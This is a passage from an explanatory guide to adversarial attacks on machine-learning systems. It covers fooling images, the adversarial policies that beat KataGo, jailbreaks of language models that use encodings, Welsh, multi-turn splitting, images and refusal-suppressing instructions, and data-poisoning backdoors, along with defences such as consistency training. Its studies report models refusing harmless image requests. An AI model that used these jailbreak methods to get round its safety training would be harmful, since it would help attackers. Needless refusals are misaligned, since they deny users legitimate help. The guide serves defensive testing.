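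On digits, both versions reached a median confidence of 99.99% within 200 rounds. On ImageNet, the static images had a median confidence of only about 22% after 20,000 rounds, although for 45 classes the search found images that scored at least 99%. The regular patterns reached a median of 88% after 5,000 rounds, about the same as for real photographs. Many of them contained some feature of the class, such as red stitching for a baseball. Nguyen and colleagues think artificial images can score this high because a classifier only has to separate the classes from one another, so it may assign a class a region far larger than the part that real examples occupy. An image deep inside the region can get high confidence without being near any example.

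Many of the images also fooled networks they weren't evolved on. When the researchers trained two ImageNet networks that differed only in their starting weights, about 64% of the images evolved on one got the same label from the other. Between AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which have different designs, the figure was around 20%, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 classes. Averaging the confidence of three networks didn't prevent the attack, and the search still found images with at least 90% average confidence for 231 classes.

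Nguyen and colleagues then retrained the networks with an extra class for fooling images. This failed for digits. After 15 rounds of attack and retraining, fooling images made up a quarter of the training set, but evolution still produced new ones that the network classified as digits with 99.99% confidence. On ImageNet, one round of retraining cut the network's median confidence in newly evolved images from 88% to 12%. The retrained network also put 45 of 70 pattern images from an unrelated website in the extra class, although people had bred those images to look like real objects. It had apparently learned the general style of the pattern generator. That helps against an attacker who uses the same generator, but the experiment is no evidence of protection against other kinds of image.

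### Are tiny changes to an input a form of extrapolation?

Fooling images are plainly unlike the training data. It's less obvious that the better-known adversarial examples count as unfamiliar, because they are photographs altered so slightly that people see no difference.

One early explanation relies only on the linear behaviour described in the previous section. A small colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers, each scaled to between 0 and 1. Suppose the margin between two classes is a weighted sum of these numbers, with weights of about 0.05 in size. If the attacker shifts every number by 0.03 in whichever direction lowers the margin, the margin falls by 3,072 × 0.05 × 0.03, or about 4.6. That is enough to cut confidence in the right class from 98% to 33%. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the margin by less than 0.1, so a test with random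 noise would miss the problem.

The off-manifold account may explain why the model has those weights. It holds that natural images lie on or near a surface, called the data manifold, with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels, and that small adversarial changes push the image off it. Suppose each input consists of two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and the right answer is "yes" when x₁ is positive. In every training example x₂ is zero, so the rule "yes if x₁ + 100x₂ is positive" makes no mistakes, and training never corrects the 100. If an attacker takes the input (0.5, 0) and lowers x₂ by 0.02, the model has to extrapolate. The sum drops from 0.5 to −1.5, and the answer changes from "yes" to "no."

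*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) gives evidence for this account. The experiment approximated the manifold around a picture, then searched for adversarial examples either along it or away from it. The examples found off the manifold were much closer to the original picture. Their changes looked like faint noise, while changes along the manifold looked meaningful. For example, to turn a plane into a bird, the search along the manifold recoloured the plane and shortened its wings. This evidence is limited because nobody knows the true manifold of natural images. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) describes an earlier experiment that avoided this problem by using data from a known generator, and most of the adversarial examples it found were off the manifold.

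Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues give a different explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They argue that datasets contain patterns that predict the right answer but make no sense to people, and that a tiny change can reverse these patterns. In the two-number example, suppose x₂ is 0.01 for every "yes" and −0.01 for every "no". Giving x₂ a large weight now helps the model predict correctly. But lowering x₂ by 0.02 turns (0.5, 0.01) into (0.5, −0.01), and the sum falls from 1.5 to −0.5.

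In their best-known experiment, Ilyas and colleagues altered images slightly so that a network assigned them to a wrong class, then labelled them with that class. To a person, the training set looked mislabelled. A new network trained only on this set still classified ordinary, correctly labelled images much better than chance, so the small alterations must have carried real information about the classes.

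The two accounts overlap more than their supporters suggest. In the second version of the example, −0.01 is an ordinary value of x₂, but it never occurs with a positive x₁, so the altered input is still out of distribution by the density definition. The difference is whether the model's response to it is an accident of training or something it learned from the data.

*Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) finds that adversarial examples that stay on the manifold are also powerful. Adversarial training (training on attacked inputs with the correct labels) neglects them, the paper finds, because it concentrates on directions off the manifold.

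Each view suggests a different defence. If adversarial examples lie off the manifold, the system could reject off-manifold inputs or move them back onto the manifold before classifying them. If brittle but predictive patterns cause the errors, the firm has to stop the model from using those patterns, which may reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs. If the examples lie on the manifold, they are ordinary mistakes that an honest user could also trigger, so more data and a better model should help.

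There is fairly good evidence that most tiny-change examples leave the manifold, but defences built on that idea have a poor record, as *When adversarial examples are excusable* acknowledges. An attacker can search for inputs that both fool the model and pass a filter for strange inputs (a later section covers attacks on out-of-distribution detectors). So a firm shouldn't rely on such a filter alone. It should run one search restricted to payments that look ordinary and another without that restriction, and fix the problems it finds in each.

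### Training an opponent to beat a Go program

The clearest measurements of this kind of attack come from the board game Go. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19, and try to surround territory. Players capture a group of the opponent's stones by surrounding it completely. An attacker can influence the game only by making legal moves.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) introduced the approach in *Adversarial Policies*. They trained new opponents to make simulated humanoid robots perform badly. The robots had learned by playing against copies of themselves. They were well below human ability, so stronger systems might still be immune.

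Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, with a search through possible continuations. The size of the search is measured in visits per move. The program learned almost entirely from games against itself. Self-play can remove weaknesses, because each copy of the program benefits from exploiting the other's mistakes, but only weaknesses that the copies come across.

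Wang and colleagues could run KataGo's network on any position but didn't use its weights. Their training worked as follows:

1. They froze a copy of KataGo, which they called the victim, and started the attacking program, the adversary, from random weights.
2. The two played each other, and the adversary learned only from its own moves, so that it would learn to exploit the victim and not to imitate it.
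3. When the adversary looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Ordinary self-play would have assumed that the opponent plays like oneself.
4. The first victims were early, weak versions of KataGo. Whenever the adversary won often enough, the researchers switched to a later version or allowed the victim more search.

The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early. Go ends when both players pass, and under the scoring rules KataGo was trained on, an area that still contains enemy stones earns no points. The adversary left a few stones in KataGo's territory, KataGo passed before capturing them, and the adversary then passed and won. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and was trained with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

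Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing when that could still affect the result. The first adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched version. The researchers repeated the attack, and the new adversary exploited a much more serious weakness. It led KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. This cyclic attack took about 14% as much compute as training KataGo. It won all 1,048 games against the patched program without search and 95.7% of 1,052 games at 4,096 visits, where Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

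More search helped KataGo, but the adversary still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million visits per move, which takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware. With so few games, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 84%.

The adversary plays Go so badly that human amateurs beat it. Wang and colleagues treat this as evidence of a real exploit, because a program that was simply better at Go than KataGo would beat the amateurs too. KataGo's own win estimates gave no useful warning. They stayed above 99% for most of a typical lost game and often collapsed only one move before the capture.

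### Why self-play left the gap, and how people use it

The likely reason is that cyclic positions were too rare in KataGo's training games. A commenter under *Go has been un-solved*, apparently KataGo's developer, estimates that they made up much less than a few tenths of a percent of positions, too few for the network to learn a method that works on rings in general. Once the project started a few tenths of a percent of its self-play games from such positions, the network's predictions changed dramatically within two months. Cyclic positions are legal and use familiar pieces, but handling them counts as extrapolation under the density definition because they hardly ever occurred in the training games.

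Wang and colleagues also tested the adversary, without further training, against two other strong programs. It won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These win rates understate how vulnerable the two programs are, because the adversary was still using KataGo's network to predict its opponents' replies and kept mispredicting them.

One of the researchers, an expert player, did much better after studying the adversary's games and learning to use its strategy without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, normally a hopeless handicap. He also beat both KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits. Other people have since used cyclic attacks against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt.

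Testers who measure transfer should therefore replay the winning inputs on another model, and also work out why those inputs succeed and try the same idea by hand. At the payments firm, a list of 30 numbers may fail after the next retraining, while the tactic of making an account look like a dormant business might keep working for years and spread from one fraudster to another.

### Three defences against the cyclic attack

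*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. The first was KataGo's own, which started a small share of self-play games from hand-made cyclic positions. In the second, a new adversary attacked in each of nine rounds and the victim trained against it, with 18% of the victim's games in each round played against the latest adversary. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. KataGo's developer had suggested that the convolutional design might have led the network to judge groups by a local method that fails on large rings.

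For each defence, Tseng and colleagues trained new adversaries against the finished system.

| Defence | Result against earlier attacks | Newly trained adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Games started from cyclic positions (December 2023 network) | Defends well against the original adversary | 91% at 512 visits with a new kind of attack; 65% at 4,096 with a cyclic attack |
| The same, with positions from those two attacks added (May 2024 network) | Not stated separately | 56% at 65,536 visits |
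| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | Loses only a few percent of games to the adversaries it trained against | 42% at 65,536 visits for the last adversary in the series; 81% at 512 visits but 4% at 4,096 for a separate one |
| Vision transformer | Loses 2.5% of games to the original adversary at 512 visits | 78% at 65,536 visits |

The new kind of attack in the first row is the gift attack. KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, as if it could then take one back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture. The network's inputs mark moves that this rule makes illegal, so it had the information it needed to avoid the mistake. Tseng and colleagues found this attack by starting from an early version of the old adversary, from before it had converged on rings. Testers can likewise start some searches from scratch or from half-trained attacks, since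 a search that starts from the old exploit tends to find variations of it.

The second defence increased the compute needed for attacks at high search settings. The separate adversary in the third row used less than 5% of the victim's training compute and was effective at 512 visits, but further training barely improved its results at 4,096. The final adversary in the series still won 42% of its games at a much higher setting, using 26% of the victim's compute. Both adversaries still relied on rings, but varied the ring's size, its place on the board and the stones inside it. These changes make little difference to a human defender, but they were enough to defeat the network.

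In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of this research, KataGo's developer suggests that the defence failed because there are combinatorially many kinds of cyclic fight, and an adversary has little reason to look for more once it has found one that works. If such fights varied in only six ways, with five possibilities for each, there would be 15,625 kinds. Nine rounds of training cover very few of them, so the defence works only if the network learns the general idea of a ring from a few examples, and it apparently didn't.

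The transformer result largely rules out the convolutional design as the cause, although Tseng and colleagues allow that a much deeper transformer might do better. They consider self-play a likely remaining explanation. They also found that defending against any fixed attack takes much less compute than finding a new one. In the nine-round experiment, training the adversaries took 18 times as much compute as training the victim. A defender who could generate many varied attacks with little compute might eventually cover enough of them. The defender could also update the system while an attacker is still learning to exploit it. The payments firm is well placed to do this, because the fraudster has to practise on its live system or on an imperfect copy.

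### Do newer Go programs still fail?

The newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, and KataGo has improved since. KataGo's training site lists a large new network from April 2026 as its strongest, and *Transformers are here*, a notice from AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports that KataGo has also released transformer networks that play better. Neither page includes a test against adversaries. Tseng and colleagues didn't test these networks, but their results give little reason to assume that greater strength or a change to transformers has fixed the weakness.

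Two 2026 reports of people beating Go programs don't measure how vulnerable current programs are to adversarial attacks. In July, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone head start, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). He had studied the program for months, but he won the deciding game with calm territorial play, and nothing in the account suggests a cyclic attack, so the match is evidence about ordinary playing strength. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), a user's post on a Chinese news site, reports a claim that former champion Ke Jie made in an August livestream. He said people can now beat the best programs by playing deliberately foolish, chaotic moves, even after giving the program nine stones. His description resembles the published attacks, but the post doesn't give the program version, search setting or win rate. A proper test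 would require training a new adversary against a 2026 network and reporting its results at several search settings.

### Intrusion and malware detection

Security teams have long hoped to use machine learning to detect attacks on computer networks, including new ones. *Outside the Closed World* (Sommer and Paxson, 2010) explained why this had rarely worked in practice. Machine learning is good at recognising things similar to its training examples, but a detector of new attacks has to recognise things that differ from them. Engineers typically train such a detector on normal traffic and treat whatever doesn't fit as hostile. This assumes that the training data cover everything normal, which is the "closed world" of the title. Real networks don't meet this assumption because harmless traffic varies enormously and keeps changing.

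Even a low error rate also causes problems in this setting. Suppose a company's network handles ten million connections a day, of which 100 belong to attacks. A detector that catches 99% of the attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless connections will raise about 10,000 false alarms for 99 real ones. Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real, so staff will soon stop checking them. If they raise the threshold to reduce the false alarms, they also make it easier for attackers to avoid detection.

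Someone attacking such a detector can make the attack resemble normal traffic, so that it is no longer unfamiliar enough to trigger an alarm. Or, if the model was trained on labelled examples of known attacks, he can look for an unfamiliar form that the model happens to classify as harmless. This second problem is severe for malware detectors because a malware author only has to keep the program working, whereas an image attacker usually has to keep the picture looking the same. The malware author can add unused data, reorder parts of the file or compress it, so the set A is very large and includes files that look nothing like the original.

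Testers should therefore define A by what the program or connection still does after the change, and run each altered sample in isolation to confirm that it still works. They should also train the detector only on data older than the test data and leave some whole families of attack out of training. A random split puts near-copies of the same attack in both the training and test sets, so the accuracy figure mostly measures how well the detector recognises attacks it has already seen.

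## Testing where a language model's safety training stops

The searches in the previous section look for inputs that make a model give a wrong answer. Someone attacking the payments firm's support assistant may instead want a correct answer that the assistant should refuse to give, such as how to get a stolen card past the firm's identity checks. After a language model has acquired most of its abilities, developers use safety training to teach it to refuse such requests. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer anyway. Many jailbreaks work because they put the request in a form that the safety training didn't cover.

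### Why abilities reach further than refusals

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. The text includes many languages, file formats and encodings, and the model picks up some ability in a lot of them. Welsh makes up only 0.012% of one widely used web scrape, compared with 43% for English, according to Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues in *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* (2025), but many models can still follow instructions in it.

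Safety training uses far less data, and the data is less varied. For example, *Speak Out of Turn* (2024) points out that little of the safety data consists of conversations with several turns. Suppose that every request in the safety data is in plain English. The rules "refuse to help with fraud" and "refuse to help with fraud when the request is in plain English" then fit the data equally well. This is another case of underspecification, because the data doesn't determine which rule the model will apply to a request in Welsh.

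*Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) reproduces this gap on a small scale. The experiment used artificial strings in which any of three cue tokens meant that the model should count a certain symbol. The researchers then fine-tuned the model to count a different symbol, using only one of the cues. Afterward, the model seemed to have lost its original ability when given that cue, but it still counted the original symbol when given either of the others. Tests on the model's internal numbers gave similar results for both kinds of cue, so fine-tuning had apparently left the ability in place and only changed when the model used it.

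### Two ways for a refusal to fail

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives the standard account of jailbreaks, which distinguishes two ways that safety training fails. In mismatched generalisation, a model's abilities extend to inputs that its safety training doesn't cover. Competing objectives arise because developers train a model both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. An attacker can exploit this by adding an instruction that the model can follow only by not refusing.

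Wei and colleagues tried about 30 attacks on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, using 32 requests based on the companies' own safety tests. They read every reply and labelled it as a refusal, an on-topic answer or unclear. For both models, every request got an answer under at least one attack. On 317 further requests, at least one of the three best attacks succeeded 96% of the time on GPT-4 and 99% on Claude. Both models are long out of date, but the experiments also show how to tell the two failures apart.

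To test for competing objectives, a tester keeps the request in plain language and changes only the added instruction. One attack told GPT-4 to begin its reply eagerly, after which a refusal was unlikely, and GPT-4 answered 22% of the requests. When told to begin with a neutral greeting instead, it answered 6%. Another attack set rules against the usual wording of a refusal, and GPT-4 answered 25%. With those rules reversed, it answered none.

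A test for mismatched generalisation changes the form of the request without adding pressure. When Wei and colleagues wrote harmful requests in a common text encoding, GPT-4 answered 34% of them and Claude answered 38%. GPT-4's greater capability made it more vulnerable than the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, which answered only 3% because it couldn't read the encoding. GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies were unclear 91% of the time, and it also failed on a harmless encoded request.

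However, this attack also told the model to write its reply in the encoding. When only the request was encoded, GPT-4 answered 3 of the 32 requests (9%) and Claude answered none. Wei and colleagues suggest that the encoded reply matters because the words a model has already written influence whether it goes on to refuse, which the attack with the dictated opening also exploits. So the best-known example of mismatched generalisation seems to work partly for another reason. Testers who want to measure the effect of a request's form have to keep everything else the same.

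Wei and colleagues couldn't see how the companies had trained their models, so their evidence for both explanations is indirect. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls their account a hypothesis. The two failures can occur together. *Speak Out of Turn* argues that long conversations push the model to keep following instructions and are rare in safety data.

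### A restatement test

Broomfield and colleagues turn the idea into a precise requirement. It applies to a set of requests and a transformation that keeps their meaning, such as translation. A model passes if, whenever it responds safely to one version of a request, it also responds safely to the other. No large model is likely to pass perfectly, but the firm can measure how far its assistant falls short.

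1. Write a few hundred requests that the assistant should refuse, based on the statement of intended use. Choose ones for which a full answer would do little harm if it leaked from the test. Ask each of them several times in plain English, and keep those that the assistant always refuses.
2. Write a harmless twin for each request, with a similar subject, length and difficulty.
3. Choose forms of several kinds: other languages, other text formats, several turns in place of one, and pictures or speech if the assistant accepts them. Have someone check that the meaning survives.
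4. Put the harmless twins into each form first. Count how many the assistant answers correctly, and how many it refuses.
5. Put the prohibited requests into the same forms, and label each reply as a refusal, an answer or unclear.
6. Ask the prohibited requests in plain English once more. The assistant's replies vary at random, so a few requests that it refused during selection will get an answer this time, and this gives the baseline.

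Here are invented results for the payments firm. Each row covers 200 prohibited requests and their 200 harmless twins. The number of twins the assistant answered correctly is an estimate of how many of the 200 prohibited requests it understood. The last column divides the number of prohibited requests it answered by that estimate.

| Form | Twins answered correctly | Twins refused | Prohibited requests answered | Answered, as a share of those understood |
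|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain English, asked again | 196 | 2 | 4 | 2% |
| Welsh | 180 | 4 | 36 | 20% |
| Text encoding | 30 | 2 | 12 | 40% |
| Five turns | 190 | 3 | 19 | 10% |
| Photograph of the text | 60 | 130 | 4 | Can't tell |

The encoding could become a bigger problem than Welsh, even though the assistant answered only 12 encoded requests, compared with 36 in Welsh. It understood only about 30 of the encoded requests, and it answered 40% of those. If the firm replaced the assistant with a model that read the encoding as well as this one reads Welsh, and nothing else changed, the new model would answer 72 encoded requests. The 40% is a rough figure, since with 12 answers out of 30 the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 58%.

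The assistant seems safe when requests arrive as photographs, but it also refuses most of the harmless requests sent that way. It has probably learned to refuse photographs of text whatever the request, so a customer who sends a photograph of a letter from the bank would get no help. Similar refusals happen in practice. Broomfield and colleagues found that a Claude Sonnet model refused 69% of harmless requests presented in unusual image formats, and Wei and colleagues report that Claude v1.3 refused even a harmless request that came with a role-play attack.

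For the forms that fail, the tester can then check whether adding an instruction that discourages refusal makes the problem worse. This takes four measurements: requests in English and Welsh, each with and without the instruction. Suppose the model answers 2% of requests in English, 6% in English with the instruction, 20% in Welsh and 45% in Welsh with the instruction. The instruction alone adds 4 points and Welsh alone adds 18, but together they add 43. A tester who measured the two effects separately and added them would expect an increase of 22 points, about half the actual one.

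### What restatement tests have found

Broomfield and colleagues ran the largest tests of this kind described here. For the tests on conversation structure, they wrote 4,136 harmful instructions in six versions each, giving the instruction either in one turn or over several. Overall, 21% of single-turn attacks and 24% of multi-turn attacks succeeded, but the results varied widely between models. When the instructions asked for a reply in Welsh, a preview version of GPT-4 gave harmful replies 58% of the time in the single-turn version and only 4% in the multi-turn version. Claude 3 Opus was more vulnerable to split requests, as 42% of the successful attacks on it worked only over several turns and 8% worked only in one.

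All six versions contained a sentence suggesting how the harmful reply should begin, which is a form of pressure. The comparison between one turn and several is still fair because both included that sentence, but the absolute rates reflect this pressure as well as mismatched generalisation.

The image tests used 500 other instructions, each as plain text and as pictures of text. With plain English text, the success rate was between 1% and 10% for all six models. With an ordinary picture of the text, it rose to 72% for Gemini 1.5 Flash but fell to zero for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the text was split over several pictures, the rate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 25%. GPT-4o mini resisted both kinds of picture, but the rate reached 46% when the pictures contained a simple colour code. No single format had the highest success rate against every model, so a firm can't rely on test results from someone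 else's model. An automatic grader scored each reply from 0 to 1 for harmful help, and any score above 0 counted as a success, which is a low threshold.

Translation results are harder to interpret, because the grader gave a 0 both to refusals and to replies that showed the model hadn't understood. Instructions in pictures succeeded 22% of the time in English but only 9% in Welsh and Tamil. Broomfield and colleagues attribute this to poor comprehension, reporting that models properly understood just 3% of the Welsh and Tamil pictures. That figure is inconsistent with the 9% success rate, since a model can hardly give harmful help with instructions it doesn't understand. The comprehension figure probably uses a stricter standard or a different sample. The 9% average also depends heavily on one result, an 86% success rate against GPT-4o with single pictures of Welsh text. Without it, the average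 would be about 5%.

*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, by Shida, Imai and Kansa of Aladdin Security (2026), reports tests of inputs that combine several known techniques. The tests used gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, with ten requests in each of seven subjects. A single technique succeeded in one of the seven subjects (14.3%), and a combination of three succeeded in five (71.4%). With so few subjects, the percentages are less precise than they look. If the combination were no better than the single technique, a gap this large would still appear by chance about one time in ten. Two of the techniques together did as well as all three. The published comparison doesn't give rates for two of the three techniques on their own, so it's unclear how much combining them added.

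Shida and colleagues present the result as evidence of mismatched generalisation, arguing that the model had learned to resist each technique but not the combination. But their techniques include an educational framing and an expert role, and elsewhere they list educational framing under competing objectives. They also propose that combined tasks overload the model's reasoning about safety, but they didn't measure this. The four-way comparison above would help separate these explanations.

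Breaking a request off mid-sentence is a less obvious change of form. Kim, Park and Choi (2026), in *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models*, tested six open models on harmful requests with nine kinds of unfinished ending. Every model gave harmful answers more often to the unfinished requests than to complete ones. When a model did refuse, it usually finished the sentence first. Competing objectives probably contribute here as well, because pretraining rewards a smooth continuation and a refusal in mid-sentence would interrupt it.

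### Where frontier models stand

Xander Davies's team at the UK's AI Security Institute tests models for leading developers. It looks for universal jailbreaks, methods that reliably get a model to help with a harmful project over many interactions. In a talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies reported that the team had broken every model it had tried, but that some had become much harder to break. Breaking one model took about 10 minutes with an attack that was already public, while breaking another, released six months later, took more than seven hours.

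Protection varied by type of harm and by model. On a single model, the team needed about five hours to get help with biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Across the latest models from different companies, the time ranged from 30 minutes to five hours. Davies attributes the gains mainly to targeted measures such as extra training and separate classifiers that monitor the conversation. In a public competition, more capable models were only slightly more robust, which supports Wei and colleagues' prediction that larger models and more data wouldn't solve the problem by themselves.

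These results are less reassuring for the payments firm, which downloaded its model's weights and so doesn't get the classifiers that a company runs around its own service. A fraudster can download the same weights and practise on them without the firm noticing. The firm's prohibited subjects, such as card fraud, may also be among those that developers have worked on least.

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8*, and other models, compared several systems that were at or near the frontier in January 2026. The table gives the percentage of responses they judged safe. "Under attack" means they used published jailbreak methods.

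| Model | Text, standard tests | Text, under attack | Text, 18 languages | Text with images, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 91.6 | 54.3 | 77.5 | 97.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.1 | 41.2 | 67.0 | 75.4 |
| Qwen3-VL | 80.2 | 33.4 | 64.0 | 78.9 |
| Doubao 1.8 | 82.1 | 31.4 | 51.8 | 58.7 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 66.6 | 46.4 | 46.0 | 68.3 |

All five models did much worse under attack than on the standard text tests. Ma and colleagues describe GPT-5.2's performance as consistently high even against jailbreaks, which is hard to reconcile with its score of 54%.

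The columns used different requests, so the table doesn't show how restating the same request changes a model's response. The lower scores in the third column could come from the languages or from harder questions. The last column seems to contradict the earlier finding that pictures weaken refusals, since all five models were safer under attack with images than with text alone. Developers may have improved their image training since 2024, or the image attacks may have been weaker. To find out, a firm has to test the same requests both as text alone and with images.

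### Adding the missing forms to the safety data

Training a model on the forms of harmful request it failed to refuse can work for those forms but still leave it open to others. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role play. Every role-play attack on it failed, but other attacks still succeeded on every request in the main test set.

Kim and colleagues tested whether such training carries over to new forms. They fine-tuned a Llama 3 model to refuse abruptly after three of their nine kinds of unfinished ending. The model clearly improved on only one of these three. It also improved on one of the six kinds left out of training, but stayed about the same or got worse on most of the rest. The researchers suggest that the model learned to react to a few distinctive phrases, since more common phrases also appear in much harmless text.

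The same tuning made a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters give harmful answers more often. That model normally reinterprets harmful requests in a safe way, and the tuning pushed it towards blunt refusals that didn't fit this approach. A firm should therefore check how its model already responds to harmful requests before writing new training examples.

More encouragingly, *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2026) extracted a direction in a model's internal numbers from one class of jailbreak, and using that direction as a countermeasure also reduced the success of other, quite different classes. The effective jailbreaks appeared to weaken the model's internal signal that a request was harmful. If many jailbreaks work this way, a defence that restores the signal wouldn't need examples of each one. Such a defence requires access to the model's internals, which the payments firm has.

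### Consistency training

Consistency training uses pairs of prompts that should get the same response, such as a plain harmful request and a disguised version of it. The model already refuses the plain version, and training teaches it to refuse the disguised one too. In the simpler variant, a frozen copy of the model first answers the plain requests, and fine-tuning then teaches the model to give those answers to the disguised requests.

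Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, change where the answers come from. At every step the model being trained, the student, writes its own reply to the disguised request. The frozen copy, the teacher, sees only the plain request and rates each token of that reply. For token t, the training signal is

δ = log(student's probability of token t) − log(teacher's probability of token t).

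Suppose the student's reply to a disguised request starts by agreeing to help, and the student gave that first token a probability of 0.6. The teacher, given the plain request, assigns it 0.01. Then δ = log(0.6/0.01), which is about 4.1, and the update makes the token less likely. If the student had started with a refusal that had a probability of 0.3 under the student and 0.9 under the teacher, δ would be about −1.1, and the update would make the refusal more likely. The student trains on its own replies, so the signal changes as its behaviour does.

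Han and colleagues trained three small open models on 100 harmful requests and disguised versions of them, then tested the models on 100 other requests disguised in a similar way. Before training, the disguises worked on 32% to 38% of the test requests. After training, they worked on at most 1% with the new method and 4% with the simpler one.

For a harder test, they trained a separate attacker model against each defended model, rewarding it for getting harmful replies. The attacker succeeded on 97% of requests to models without the defensive training and on almost none to models trained with the new method. The paper gives conflicting figures for the simpler method. The abstract implies an average success rate of 13%, while the introduction gives 87% and the results section gives 5%. The 5% figure is probably correct, because it matches the average of the rates for the individual models,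 which were 12%, 4% and close to zero. By those rates, the new method was clearly more robust than the simpler one on only one of the three models.

The new method had a larger advantage in preserving the models' other abilities. The simpler method reduced gpt-oss-20b to single-digit accuracy on three general tests of science, mathematics and following instructions, and made it refuse many more harmless requests. The new method preserved much more of the model's ability. However, training the three models against jailbreaks took about 16 hours with the new method, compared with roughly 20 minutes with the simpler one.

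The evidence on unfamiliar forms is limited. The test requests were new, but they were disguised in the same style as those in training. The trained attacker could depart from that style, so it partly tested new forms, but the experiment didn't include other languages, encodings or pictures. A separate experiment on safety warnings (such as telling a parent about a choking hazard) did test subjects absent from training. There the new method beat ordinary fine-tuning on two of three models and matched it on the third.

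The method also relies on the teacher giving the right response to the plain request. If the assistant already helps with some kind of fraud when asked in plain English, consistency training will teach it to help in Welsh too. The firm should include disguised versions of harmless requests in the training pairs so that the assistant doesn't learn to refuse every request in an unusual form.

### Restating the request before answering

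A system can convert each request into a form that the safety training covers, instead of extending the refusals to new forms. Broomfield and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite every input as a plain English instruction, then gave the rewrite back to GPT-4o. If the model refused the rewrite, the system returned the refusal. Otherwise, the model answered the original input.

This cut the success rate from 44% to 6% for the two kinds of image attack that had worked best against GPT-4o, while the share of harmless requests refused rose from 13% to 17%. Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails, a widely used alternative, cut the success rate to 7% but refused 42% of harmless requests. The rewriting step needed no training on the image formats, so the test used formats it hadn't been prepared for. But none of the attacks was designed to get past it, and an attacker might be able to write a request that looks harmless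 after rewriting. The rewriting model must also understand everything the assistant does, because a request may get through if it uses an encoding that only the assistant can read.

Reasoning about policy works in a similar way, except that the model does the restating itself. Developers train it to work out whether a request is allowed before it answers. This should help with unfamiliar forms, because the model has to spell out what the request means. It isn't enough on its own. According to Shida and colleagues, gpt-oss-20b has had this training, but their combined inputs still worked in most of the subjects they tried. Hung, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *Into the Gray Zone* that fine-tuning a model to follow a policy-guided safeguard lowered attack success and kept the model helpful. They designed it for requests whose specialist context makes it hard to tell safe from harmful,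 so the result is only weak evidence that it would work on encodings or pictures.

Whichever remedy the firm chooses, it should keep some forms out of the training data. It could train on the Welsh and five-turn versions and save the encoding and the photographs for the test. If training reduces the share of prohibited requests answered from 20% to 1% in Welsh but leaves it at 40% in the encoding, the firm has fixed little beyond Welsh. Once it trains on the encoding too, it needs another unused form for the next test.

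## Examining how training data can plant behaviour outside its own subject

So far the attacker has had to work with the model as the firm built it. A vendor who sells customer-service conversations to the payments firm as training data can change the model itself, and the change may affect its behaviour on subjects the conversations never mention.

In an ordinary backdoor attack, the training data contain both the trigger and the response. For example, the attacker writes documents in which a rare phrase comes just before some unusual output.

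### How many documents an ordinary backdoor needs

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs stays nearly constant as models grow. Researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make attacks less practical on larger models because they train on more text. The team, mainly from the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving the larger ones proportionally more text. Into each model's training data they randomly mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to teach it to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They trained 72 models in total, using three random seeds for each setup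 and varying the amount of clean text in some extra runs.

A hundred documents didn't reliably plant the backdoor in any model, but 250 did at every size. Those 250 contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's. The team measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict token by token. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant the text was visibly damaged. In Anthropic's charts, the final rise with 250 documents was about 240 for the smallest model and between 400 and 520 for the others.

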